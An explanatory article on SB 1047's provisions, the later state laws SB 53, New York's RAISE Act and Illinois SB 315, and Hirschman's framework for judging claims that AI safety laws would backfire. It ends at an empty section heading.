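# Claims that AI safety laws such as California's SB 1047 would backfire

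## What would SB 1047 have required, and which laws came after it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It would have required developers of the largest and most expensive AI models to test for, and take precautions against, catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

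Many opponents said the bill would not only be costly but also defeat its own purpose by strengthening the largest companies, driving development elsewhere, or shrinking the supply of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), which safety researchers use. Wiener called it a light-touch measure. Much of that dispute depends on what was in the bill, which changed considerably during 2024.

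### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) determined which models it covered mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. A model counted as a covered model if its training both took more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and used computing that cost more than $100 million. The cost test used average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, so a company that owned its chips could not avoid coverage by citing a low internal price.

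SB 1047 would also have covered some fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on additional data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. A startup that downloaded a covered open-weight model and adapted it for $1 million would have had none of a developer's duties.

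The original developer, however, also had duties covering derivative models, which the bill defined to include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies. Read literally, the definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A copy fine-tuned more cheaply was neither a covered model nor a derivative under the bill's definitions. This looks like a drafting slip, since the developer's testing still had to address the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning.

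The bill would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update the two operation counts every year from 2027. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation, so a model that cost less than $100 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the bill. The definition of a developer did not depend on where the company had its offices.

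### What developers would have had to do

Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, and the conditions under which the developer would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. The shutdown duty would have covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, not copies of an open-weight model running on other people's machines.

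Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records that would let a third party replicate the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. To decide whether a developer had met that standard, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

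SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably severe harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

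The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such a harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without needing an agency's approval first, and could have been held liable afterwards. This makes the bill closer to a liability rule with documentation requirements than to a licensing system.

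Several provisions were there to let outsiders check the company's work:

- From January 1, 2026, each developer had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report.
- A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a yearly statement of compliance for the attorney general.
- Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) was one example, if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.
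- Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers could take concerns to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner without retaliation, even about models too small for the rest of the bill.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill through civil suits. For a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the bill's $100 million threshold, and $100 million and $300 million for a billion-dollar model. The attorney general could also have sought damages, or an injunction before any harm occurred.

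The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources. It would have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, meant to widen access for researchers and startups. The CalCompute section would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it in a budget.

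### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21. The spring version was broader than the final one in at least one respect. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost, and an alternative test could bring in other models. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between early June and late August.

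Wiener announced the most important changes on August 15, and they entered the text the following week. Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, went through them item by item. Calvin was counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, so the commentary is a supporter's, but the final text bears out the main points. The amendments removed:

- the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that would have overseen developers (its main tasks went to the Government Operations Agency)
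- the penalty of perjury for false certifications of compliance
- civil penalties for violations that caused neither harm nor an imminent threat
- a requirement that developers and cloud providers charge uniform prices.

They softened other provisions. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care" throughout. Developers had to specify their tests before release instead of before training. The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning became permanent. The successive versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) also show a smaller change in wording. The ban on release had applied where there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause critical harm, and "can" became "will".

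The same August amendments also made some duties stricter. They moved the first yearly audits up from 2028 to 2026 and made state rules for auditors binding, with penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented what they found. Developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols and audit reports, instead of sending them only to the new regulator. On balance, the amendments still narrowed a developer's legal exposure. Objections made in June or July were to a different text from the one that reached the governor.

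The Assembly passed the amended bill 48–16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day. (Press releases from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, starting with *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, give slightly different same-day counts of 49–15 and 29–9.) In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were, and warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. The legislature did not override the veto.

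Because SB 1047 never took effect, every claim about its consequences, from either side, is a prediction. The closest evidence comes from the laws that states passed afterwards, and its usefulness depends on how closely those laws resemble the bill.

### The laws that followed

Newsom signed a successor, also by Wiener, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaces the $100 million cost test with a test of company size. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and periodically send the state a summary of any assessment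 of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalty clause covers only the large ones.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no shutdown requirement and no duties for cluster operators. It also doesn't require audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, but the legislature removed that provision to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 brings back SB 1047's whistleblower protections for a narrower group of employees. It also brings back CalCompute, again only if the legislature funds it.

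New York similarly narrowed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It forbade deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban and those penalties. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and uses the same thresholds. Unlike SB 53, it requires companies to describe their safety practices "in detail", report an incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and pay for a new state office that administers the law.

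Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modeled substantially on the California and New York laws. The main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, which neither of the other states requires. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says Illinois also goes beyond California on whistleblowers, citing an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, but SB 53 already contains all three. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation.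 Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* gives a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never (vetoed 2024) | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute; also large fine-tuning runs above $10 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53; exempts academic research at New York universities | Large frontier developers, on the California and New York model |
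| Main duties | Safety protocol, reasonable care, shutdown capability, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, reports on new models | As SB 53, with more detail, plus disclosure statements and fees | Published safety framework, reports on new models, disclosure statements and fees |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
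| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million per violation |

SB 1047's penalties would have scaled with the cost of training the model, so for a billion-dollar training run, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been a hundred times SB 53's. But SB 1047 would have penalized developers only if there was harm or imminent danger, whereas under SB 53 a large company can face a fine for failing to publish a document or to follow its own framework.

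As of December 2026, SB 53 is the only one of these laws in force, and it has been for eleven months. Its record can offer some evidence about what happens when a state makes frontier developers publish their safety practices and report incidents, but very little about the effects of compulsory audits or a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills that take a milder approach to AI auditing than SB 1047. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for the Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI systems for safety risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027,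 and the agency has until the start of 2028 to develop its criteria for these organizations. The companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws regulate auditors but do not restore SB 1047's requirement that every covered developer hire one.

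## What is a perverse effect, and how can a claim of one be tested?

A law has a perverse effect when it worsens the problem its supporters wanted it to solve. A perversity claim is a claim that this has happened or will happen. People have made such claims about reforms for more than two centuries. The best-known study of them is the economist Albert Hirschman's book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which he expanded from his 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*.

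Hirschman later wrote in The American Prospect that the book was partly a polemic against the neoconservative positions on social and economic policy that seemed to be winning in the 1980s. That is a reason to separate what he showed from what he suspected, but not to dismiss his analysis.

### Three arguments against reform

Hirschman studied the opposition to three changes: the civil rights of the French Revolution, the extension of the vote in the nineteenth century, and the welfare state in the twentieth. He found opponents returning to the same arguments each time:

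- A perversity claim holds that a reform will make the problem worse.
- A futility claim holds that it will leave the problem as it is.
- A jeopardy claim holds that it will damage something else of value, such as liberty or an earlier reform.

In *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein gives recent examples. Critics of a higher minimum wage say employers will stop hiring the poorest workers, which is a perversity claim if the aim was to reduce poverty. Critics of background checks for gun buyers say the checks will do no good (futility). Critics of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic said the mandates threatened individual freedom (jeopardy).

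Perversity is the most demanding of these claims. Hirschman reserves the term for a policy that moves society in the opposite direction from the intended one, and he adds that the policy must worsen the same thing reformers promised to improve. Falling short of a goal or causing unexpected harms doesn't by itself make a policy perverse. A minimum wage that raised restaurant prices would have a side effect, but it would be perverse only if it left low-paid workers as a group worse off.

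Hirschman argues that opponents choose the most demanding claim because public opinion since the Enlightenment has mostly favored the aims that reformers proclaim. Someone who argues against relieving poverty or preventing disasters starts with a hostile audience, so it is easier to endorse the aim and argue that the proposed means will defeat it. Hirschman says that opponents do this "sincerely or otherwise", so endorsing the aim is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

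Perversity claims also have an advantage over jeopardy claims in debate. With a jeopardy claim, the audience has to weigh unlike things, such as safety and economic growth, and people who value safety more can accept the whole argument and still support the law. A perversity claim involves no such tradeoff, because if a safety law makes people less safe, even those who care only about safety should oppose it.

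Perversity and futility are hard to argue together, since a law can't both worsen a problem and leave it unchanged. Hirschman thought this was why the two arguments generally came from different critics. In practice, though, people do switch between them. The writer David Auerbach, on his blog Waggish, describes futility as a fallback for critics who have lost the argument about perversity, and notes that Hirschman found such switching extremely common. A critic can coherently say that a law will probably do nothing and might do harm, but doing so gives up the confident prediction that the law will backfire.

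### The Poor Laws and Charles Murray

Hirschman's main example is public assistance to the poor. The economic argument against it is based on how people respond when a government changes a price or a wage. If a government caps the price of bread, some flour will go to other uses and some bread will go to the black market, so the average price of bread could rise. Critics of the English Poor Laws argued similarly that if the parish supports people who don't work, more people will choose not to work, and relief will produce the poverty it was supposed to reduce. Hirschman traces versions of this argument from Daniel Defoe to Alexis de Tocqueville. In 1833, the writer Edward Bulwer-Lytton called the Poor Laws "the arch-creator of distress".

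The system the critics attacked had supplemented low wages with relief since 1795, which helped keep the peace and sustain food production during the Napoleonic Wars. The critics won in 1834, when Parliament replaced it with the New Poor Law, which made the workhouse the only form of assistance and made it deliberately unpleasant. According to William Cobbett, a contemporary critic of the new law, workhouses separated inmates from their families and forced them to wear special clothing. These conditions were meant to remove the perverse incentive by making sure that nobody would want the help.

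The New Poor Law of 1834 provoked demonstrations and riots, Charles Dickens criticized it in *Oliver Twist*, and the authorities never fully applied it in the north of England. Hirschman thinks the experience discredited the perversity claim about welfare for a long time, and that this may have made the British welfare state easier to establish. The episode also shows that acting on a perversity claim can itself do harm. Parliament set out to eliminate idleness and gave little weight to how a harsher system would affect families and communities.

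The argument returned in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1971 Jay Forrester, a pioneer of computer simulation, argued that social systems are so complex that programs sometimes produce the reverse of the desired result. The same year, the sociologist Nathan Glazer argued that welfare programs add to distress by weakening the families, churches and communities that used to deal with it. Charles Murray's *Losing Ground* (1984) went back to the simpler reasoning of the 1830s, arguing that benefits gave people on low wages a strong reason to stop working and stay on welfare. Murray wrote, "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead."

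Hirschman remarks that the argument had not changed in 150 years. He doesn't say that Murray was wrong, and he states that he won't discuss the substance of the arguments against welfare. Two people who make the same argument 150 years apart could both be right. Testing Murray's claim would require comparing the number of people that benefits lifted out of poverty with the number that benefits drew into it.

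### How often do reforms backfire?

Hirschman argues that opponents of reform often appeal to the perverse effect, and that the effect is much rarer in reality than in their arguments. He gives the two claims equal weight, but he spends most of the lecture on the first and defends the second more briefly.

Hirschman first points out that perverse effects are only one kind of unintended consequence. Some unintended consequences are welcome, as when Adam Smith's self-interested merchants enrich their country. Some policies have hardly any. People are unlikely to blind themselves to qualify for disability payments, for example, and critics who worry that benefits will attract claimants seldom mention these payments. When a side effect works against a policy, it usually cancels only part of the benefit, so that "some positive margin survives", as Hirschman puts it. A currency devaluation meant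 to improve the balance of payments will also cause some inflation, which reduces the improvement but doesn't normally wipe it out.

Hirschman also argues that governments that make policy in small, repeated steps can notice when a measure starts to backfire and correct it. He acknowledges that this holds only to the extent that policy-making really is repetitive and incremental. AI legislation partly fits that description, since California, New York and Illinois have passed related laws in quick succession, and each legislature could look at the earlier texts. But correction helps only with damage that can be reversed. If a rule leads a company to build its laboratory in another country, repealing the rule may not bring the laboratory back.

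Hirschman once checked a perversity claim himself. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform, Law 200, that aimed to turn tenants into owners. Most local accounts held that it had done the opposite, because landowners evicted their tenants before the tenants could claim the land. He became suspicious because people repeated this so automatically, in newspapers, history books, and speeches from both the left and the right. He researched what the law had done and concluded that it had "a variety of useful accomplishments to its credit". This is the best evidence in the lecture that a widely believed perversity claim can be wrong.

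Perverse effects do occur, as Hirschman acknowledges, and one of his own examples is hard to dismiss as a mere reflex. In 1790, before the Terror and Napoleon's rule, Edmund Burke predicted that the French Revolution's striving for liberty would end in oligarchy and massacre. Hirschman calls Burke's ability to foresee the Revolution's course uncanny.

Hirschman gives reasons to expect perverse effects to be uncommon, along with a few examples, but he doesn't take a sample of reforms and count how many backfired. The closest thing to a tally in this literature concerns "nudges", mild interventions such as reminders, labels and default options, which researchers have tested in many trials. Sunstein, who helped to popularize nudges, reads the results as showing that some have large effects, some have modest ones, some have none and a few backfire. That fits Hirschman's expectation, but a reminder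 to pay a bill is very different from a law that makes developers liable for catastrophes, so it would be unwise to assume the same proportions apply to such laws.

### A test for perversity

Hirschman's idea of a surviving margin translates into simple arithmetic. Call the harm that a measure would prevent, if nobody changed their behavior in response, the intended reduction. Call the harm added by side effects the offsets. Then:

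**net change in harm = offsets − intended reduction**

The measure is perverse only if the result is positive. If the result is zero, the measure is futile. If it is negative, the measure helps, though perhaps by less than its supporters hoped.

Seat belts are the standard example. Belts protect people in crashes, but drivers who feel safer may take more risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000 road deaths a year and compulsory belts would prevent 400 of them if everyone drove as before.

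| Extra deaths from riskier driving | Net change in deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −300 | The law helps, but less than intended |
| 400 | 0 | The law is futile |
| 500 | +100 | The law is perverse |

All three rows contain the same side effect, so a critic who showed only that belted drivers take more risks would not have shown which row described the country. Hirschman expected something like the top row. He accepted that belts might cause some accidents, but thought total deaths were quite unlikely to rise.

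The economist Sam Peltzman published a well-known study of automobile safety regulation in 1975, and economists now often call the offset from riskier driving the Peltzman effect. Sunstein points out that Peltzman's own finding was futility (the middle row), meaning that drivers undid the regulation's benefits but did not make the outcome worse. People sometimes cite the study as if it proved that safety rules increase deaths. Offsets as large as Peltzman found would still be a serious objection to a safety rule, since the rule would impose costs and save nobody.

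A perversity claim can survive the test. The law professors Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes argued in 2014 that automatic enrollment in American retirement plans often reduces total saving, as Sunstein reports. They argued that more workers join, but many stay at the default contribution of around 3 percent of pay when they would have picked a higher rate. In another example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 workers on equal pay would have joined on their own and saved 6 percent, contributing 360 units in total. If automatic enrollment brings in 90 workers and all of them stay at 3 percent, the total falls to 270. If half of the 90 still choose 6 percent, the total rises to 405. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so only data on contribution rates can show whether the policy is perverse.

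Testing whether a law has backfired means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the law (the counterfactual), not with the year before. A seat belt law can save lives even if road deaths rise after it passes. If deaths rise from 1,000 to 1,050, but growing traffic would have pushed them to 1,200 without the law, the law has saved 150 lives.

A law is perverse if its offsets exceed the reduction it was meant to achieve, so a law that would achieve very little even if everyone cooperated needs only a small offset to become perverse. The intended reduction should be judged as an absolute amount, not as a share of the whole problem. Sunstein gives the example of an antismoking measure that prevents 1,000 early deaths a year in the United States, where smoking causes about 480,000. The measure leaves more than 99 percent of the problem in place, but at the conventional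 value of $10 million per life it is worth $10 billion a year. It would be a mistake to call this measure futile, and to show that it is perverse, a critic would have to show that it causes more than 1,000 additional deaths a year.

Testing a perversity claim also requires deciding which harm to count, and that decision can change the type of argument. Sunstein notes that if people describe a law's goal broadly enough, jeopardy starts to look like perversity. Suppose that an AI safety law meant to prevent catastrophes slows economic growth. The slowdown is a separate cost, so pointing to it is a jeopardy claim. But if the law's goal is to make people better off, the slowdown counts against the goal itself, and the same objection becomes a perversity claim. Specialists disagree about such cases. In his review *A New Book by Albert Hirschman* (1991), the political theorist John Dunn thought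 that Hirschman had misclassified Burke, whose main argument was that rebuilding the French state on democratic lines would destroy existing civil rights. On that reading, Burke was making a jeopardy claim. The fairest test of a perversity claim uses the goal that the law's supporters gave, stated before anyone knows the results. For SB 1047, that means measuring the risk of the critical harms that the bill defined.

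That choice makes the test harder to run, because catastrophes are rare. If a law cut the chance of a disaster over ten years from 2 percent to 1 percent, there would most likely be no disaster in that time with or without the law. Researchers can't observe the net change in risk directly, so they have to examine the steps by which a law might raise or lower it. For instance, someone who claims that a law would backfire by driving developers abroad needs evidence that developers leave, and a reason to think that their departure adds more risk than the law removes among those who stay.

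It's easy to list many ways a law could go wrong. Hirschman describes one such list in The American Prospect. When the United States was considering automatically deducting child support from absent fathers' wages, participants in the discussion received a memorandum of all the conceivable "unintended repercussions". Fathers might take jobs off the books, disappear and assume a new identity, or press women to have abortions. Hirschman thought such reactions were worth considering in advance, but observed that we learn very little about how often they will happen by imagining them. In terms of the test, the memorandum listed possible offsets without giving the size of any of them.

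### Does recognizing the pattern refute the argument?

Hirschman wrote in his 1991 book, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that he wanted his history of these arguments to establish "some presumption" that standard reactionary reasoning is frequently faulty. His reason was that people use the same arguments almost routinely in very different situations.

A warning that a law will backfire is weak evidence if opponents also give such warnings about most laws that don't backfire. Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 laws of some kind backfire, and that opponents predict a backfire for 90 percent of those 50 and 60 percent of the other 950. They will give 45 correct warnings and 570 false ones. Someone who hears a warning and knows nothing else about the law should put the chance of a backfire at 45 in 615, or about 7 percent, up from 5 percent before the warning.

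These numbers are made up, but they show that if opponents predict a backfire whatever the law, their prediction carries almost no information, and the listener should stay close to the starting estimate. Going below that estimate would make sense only if opponents were less likely to predict a backfire when one was really coming, and nothing in Hirschman's history suggests that. Opponents' habit of predicting backfires is therefore a good reason to ignore a bare assertion that a law will backfire, but it has no bearing on a critic who brings evidence.

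Dunn reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. He wrote that the most effective way to defeat an argument is to show either that it contains a fallacy or that it doesn't apply to the case. Recognizing what type of argument it is doesn't show either of these things. Dunn agreed that people can easily misapply the three arguments, but added that they "may sometimes convey warnings of the greatest practical urgency".

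Labeling an argument a perversity claim does little to settle whether it is right, as a later dispute shows. The behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein had argued that policies aimed at individual behavior, including many nudges, often achieve little and may draw support away from stronger measures such as taxes and regulation. Sunstein replied that this was the rhetoric of reaction, with a futility claim followed by a perversity claim. He called the perversity claim the argument from distraction.

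It seemed odd to call Chater and Loewenstein reactionaries, because they wanted far-reaching reform, the kind of change whose opponents Hirschman had studied. In *The rhetoric of reaction, extended* (2022), they pointed out that defenders of nudges can use reactionary arguments themselves, by saying that ambitious reform is hopeless and endangers the modest good that nudges do. They also identified another strategy for resisting change, which is to blame individuals for problems that the wider system causes, as when an oil company promotes personal carbon footprints. Most usefully, they noted in a footnote that pointing out that a solution backfires is "not reactionary when it is true".

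Sunstein would not disagree with that, since his own article recommends testing the three theses empirically. Apart from the name-calling, the dispute is about evidence. Chater and Loewenstein cite studies in which support for a stronger policy fell when people had a nudge as an alternative. Sunstein answers that such surveys don't show that any country went without a carbon tax because a nudge was available. His argument is stronger, because the studies only record what respondents say and the claim is about what governments do. It rests on examining the studies, and the word "reactionary" adds nothing to it.

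Chater and Loewenstein treated corporate support for individual-level measures as a clue that the measures don't work. Sunstein calls it hazardous to judge a reform good because companies dislike it, or bad because they like it. His warning matters for any law whose critics include the companies it would regulate. Those companies have an interest in saying that a costly rule will backfire, but they may also know more than anyone else about how they would respond to it.

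One of Hirschman's critics, the French sociologist Raymond Boudon, had made the perverse effect one of the main concepts in his own work. As Pierre Favre explained in *Nécessaire mais non suffisante* (1980), Boudon used the term for any unintended and unforeseen effect that arises when many people's separate actions add up. A traffic jam would qualify, even though no policy has backfired. Effects in this wide sense are everywhere, and studying them is ordinary social science. Perverse effects are plausibly rare only in Hirschman's narrower sense, in which a measure worsens the problem it was meant to solve. Reports of "perverse effects" in Boudon's sense are therefore not evidence against Hirschman's second proposition, and that proposition is no reason to doubt them.

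Boudon published his criticism in 1992 in the French journal *Le Débat*, under a title that translates as "Is Rhetoric Reactionary?" Hirschman replied in the same issue, and drew on his reply in *The Rhetoric of Reaction: Two Years Later* (1993). By then, according to Luca Meldolesi's *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!* (2020), he was describing the book as more even-handed than the one he had set out to write. He said he had asked his publisher to replace "reaction" in the title with "intransigence", but the publisher refused. He now also advised reformers to look out for the real dangers in their proposals, and to expect their opponents to be especially good at spotting them.

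That advice would make little sense if perversity claims were only a rhetorical habit and not worth investigating. Someone who recognizes the pattern in an objection to an AI law can reasonably ask how large the offset would be, what evidence supports the estimate, and how it compares with the harm the law would prevent. If the critic has no answer, the objection carries little weight, though it could still be true.

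### The matching arguments for reform

What changed Hirschman's mind about his book was the discovery, with most of it written, that reformers have stock arguments too. He added a chapter on them. Meldolesi reproduces the pairs that Hirschman drew up, which run roughly as follows:

| Argument against a reform | Matching argument for it |
|---|---|
| Perversity: acting will bring disaster | Imminent danger: failing to act will bring disaster |
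| Jeopardy: the new reform will endanger an older one | Mutual reinforcement: the new and old reforms will strengthen each other |
| Futility: the reform goes against permanent features of society, so it can't work | History on one's side: the reform is part of a movement that nobody can stop |

Hirschman called both columns "limiting cases", extreme statements that usually need qualification. In The American Prospect he asked reformers to use the arguments in the second column sparingly. He was most critical of the claim of imminent danger, which he compared to blackmail. He thought reformers should defend their policies as right and just instead of as a way to stave off "some imaginary disaster". He was more tolerant of the claim that reforms reinforce each other, because sometimes they do. But he warned that people who believe their reform has no drawbacks may come to resent anything that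 obstructs it.

Opponents of AI safety laws are likely to cite this part of his analysis, since many supporters argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. It doesn't refute those supporters, just as the first column doesn't refute their opponents, because some predicted disasters are real dangers. A review of the book in the conservative magazine Chronicles gave the example of Chiang Kai-shek, who wrongly ignored a real and imminent danger when he failed to carry out land reform in mainland China, and who ended his life in exile on Taiwan.

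The arguments from imminent danger and from perversity also concern different parts of a law's net effect. A warning of catastrophe is about how much harm there is to prevent. Supporters still have to show how much of that harm a particular law would prevent, because an ineffective law would achieve only a small reduction even if the danger were very large. A warning of backfire is about the effects that would offset the intended reduction. Establishing the net effect requires estimating both the reduction and the offsets, so neither argument is enough on its own.

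## Which objections to SB 1047 said it would backfire?

A minority of SB 1047's opponents said that it would backfire by increasing the danger it addressed. Most said instead that it would slow innovation, weaken California's economy or fail to address the real problems. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, groups the criticisms under two headings, that the bill would not have prevented certain harms and that it would slow AI development. In Hirschman's terms, these are futility and jeopardy claims.

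The bill's goal was to prevent catastrophes, so critics are claiming it would backfire only if they say it would make AI more dangerous on balance. Critics who say only that it would hamper some safety work are claiming that this would offset part of its benefit.

### Claims that AI would become less safe

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who runs the company Answer.AI, was one of the first to argue that SB 1047 could backfire. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), he told the bill's authors on April 29 that restricting open models could reduce overall safety in two ways. First, when a company publishes a model's weights, outside researchers can examine the model and report its faults, which they can't do if the weights are private. Second, if a few large companies control AI, a failure at one of them does more damage. Howard's title presents the loss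 of safety as certain, but in the text he wrote only that it "could" happen.

Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, issued a statement with the same conclusion after the legislature passed the bill on August 29. Mozilla said that AI was already becoming closed and consolidated in the hands of a few companies, and that SB 1047 would further this trend, "making AI less safe — not more". It didn't explain in the statement how consolidation would do this. Earlier that month, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) had sent Wiener a milder joint letter (the other two build or host open models). They pointed out that researchers and regulators can test open models more easily, and they asked for changes to protect people who depend on such models, but they did not say that AI as a whole would become less safe.

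Other critics also connected open models with safety, but more cautiously. R Street's June *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, which the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) also published, said that open models had been essential to safety research and to interpretability (the study of how models work internally), and that the bill could undermine progress in both. The letter described an offset, since it did not compare the lost research with the harm that the bill might prevent. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, said that the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security", according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. When the AI Alliance later called for a veto, it objected to the burden on open-source development and to greater reliance on proprietary systems, but no longer said that safety would suffer.

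Some claims that SB 1047 would backfire had little to do with open models. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told legislators on August 23 that the bill risked making the state more vulnerable to global threats. They argued that people elsewhere would build dangerous models whatever California did, and that the bill would hold back the companies that could develop defenses.

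In a message attached to an *Open Letter* urging Newsom to veto the bill, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, argued that it would make trying new safety methods legally riskier. Developers can't know in advance what a court will accept as reasonable care, he said, so their safest legal course is to do what everyone else does. He argued that practices would freeze as a result, and that this "monoculture" would undermine safety. The bill's text gives his argument some support, because courts could have compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies.

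Newsom (2024) raised a related worry in his veto message. He warned that the bill could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as those it covered. He didn't say that the total danger would rise. A false sense of security would increase it only if people who felt protected took fewer precautions, or put less pressure on companies to take them.

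Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm whose funds hold investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that hackers could exploit the required shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", as easily as regulators could use it, much like a backdoor in encryption software. That would offset some of the bill's safety benefit. The effect would probably be small under the final text, which limited the duty to models that the developer controlled, because a company can already turn off a model running on its own servers.

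Even among people who wanted a veto, only a minority argued that the bill would backfire. More than 70 signers of the *Open Letter* added personal messages, and only two, Chilson and IBM's director of AI open innovation, said outright that the bill would make AI less safe. The IBM director blamed the loss of open development. Two more, Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley and Arun Rao of UCLA, said the bill would end open-source development that safety research needs. Most of the rest wrote about startups, open source and California's lead in technology.

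None of the critics who said the bill would backfire estimated how much danger it would add or remove. Most of them wrote about safety in general, but the bill dealt with mass casualties and comparable disasters. Safety in general could get worse even as the risk of such disasters fell, for example if less outside testing left more ordinary faults in AI products but better safeguards made a biological attack less likely.

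### Lost innovation and missed targets

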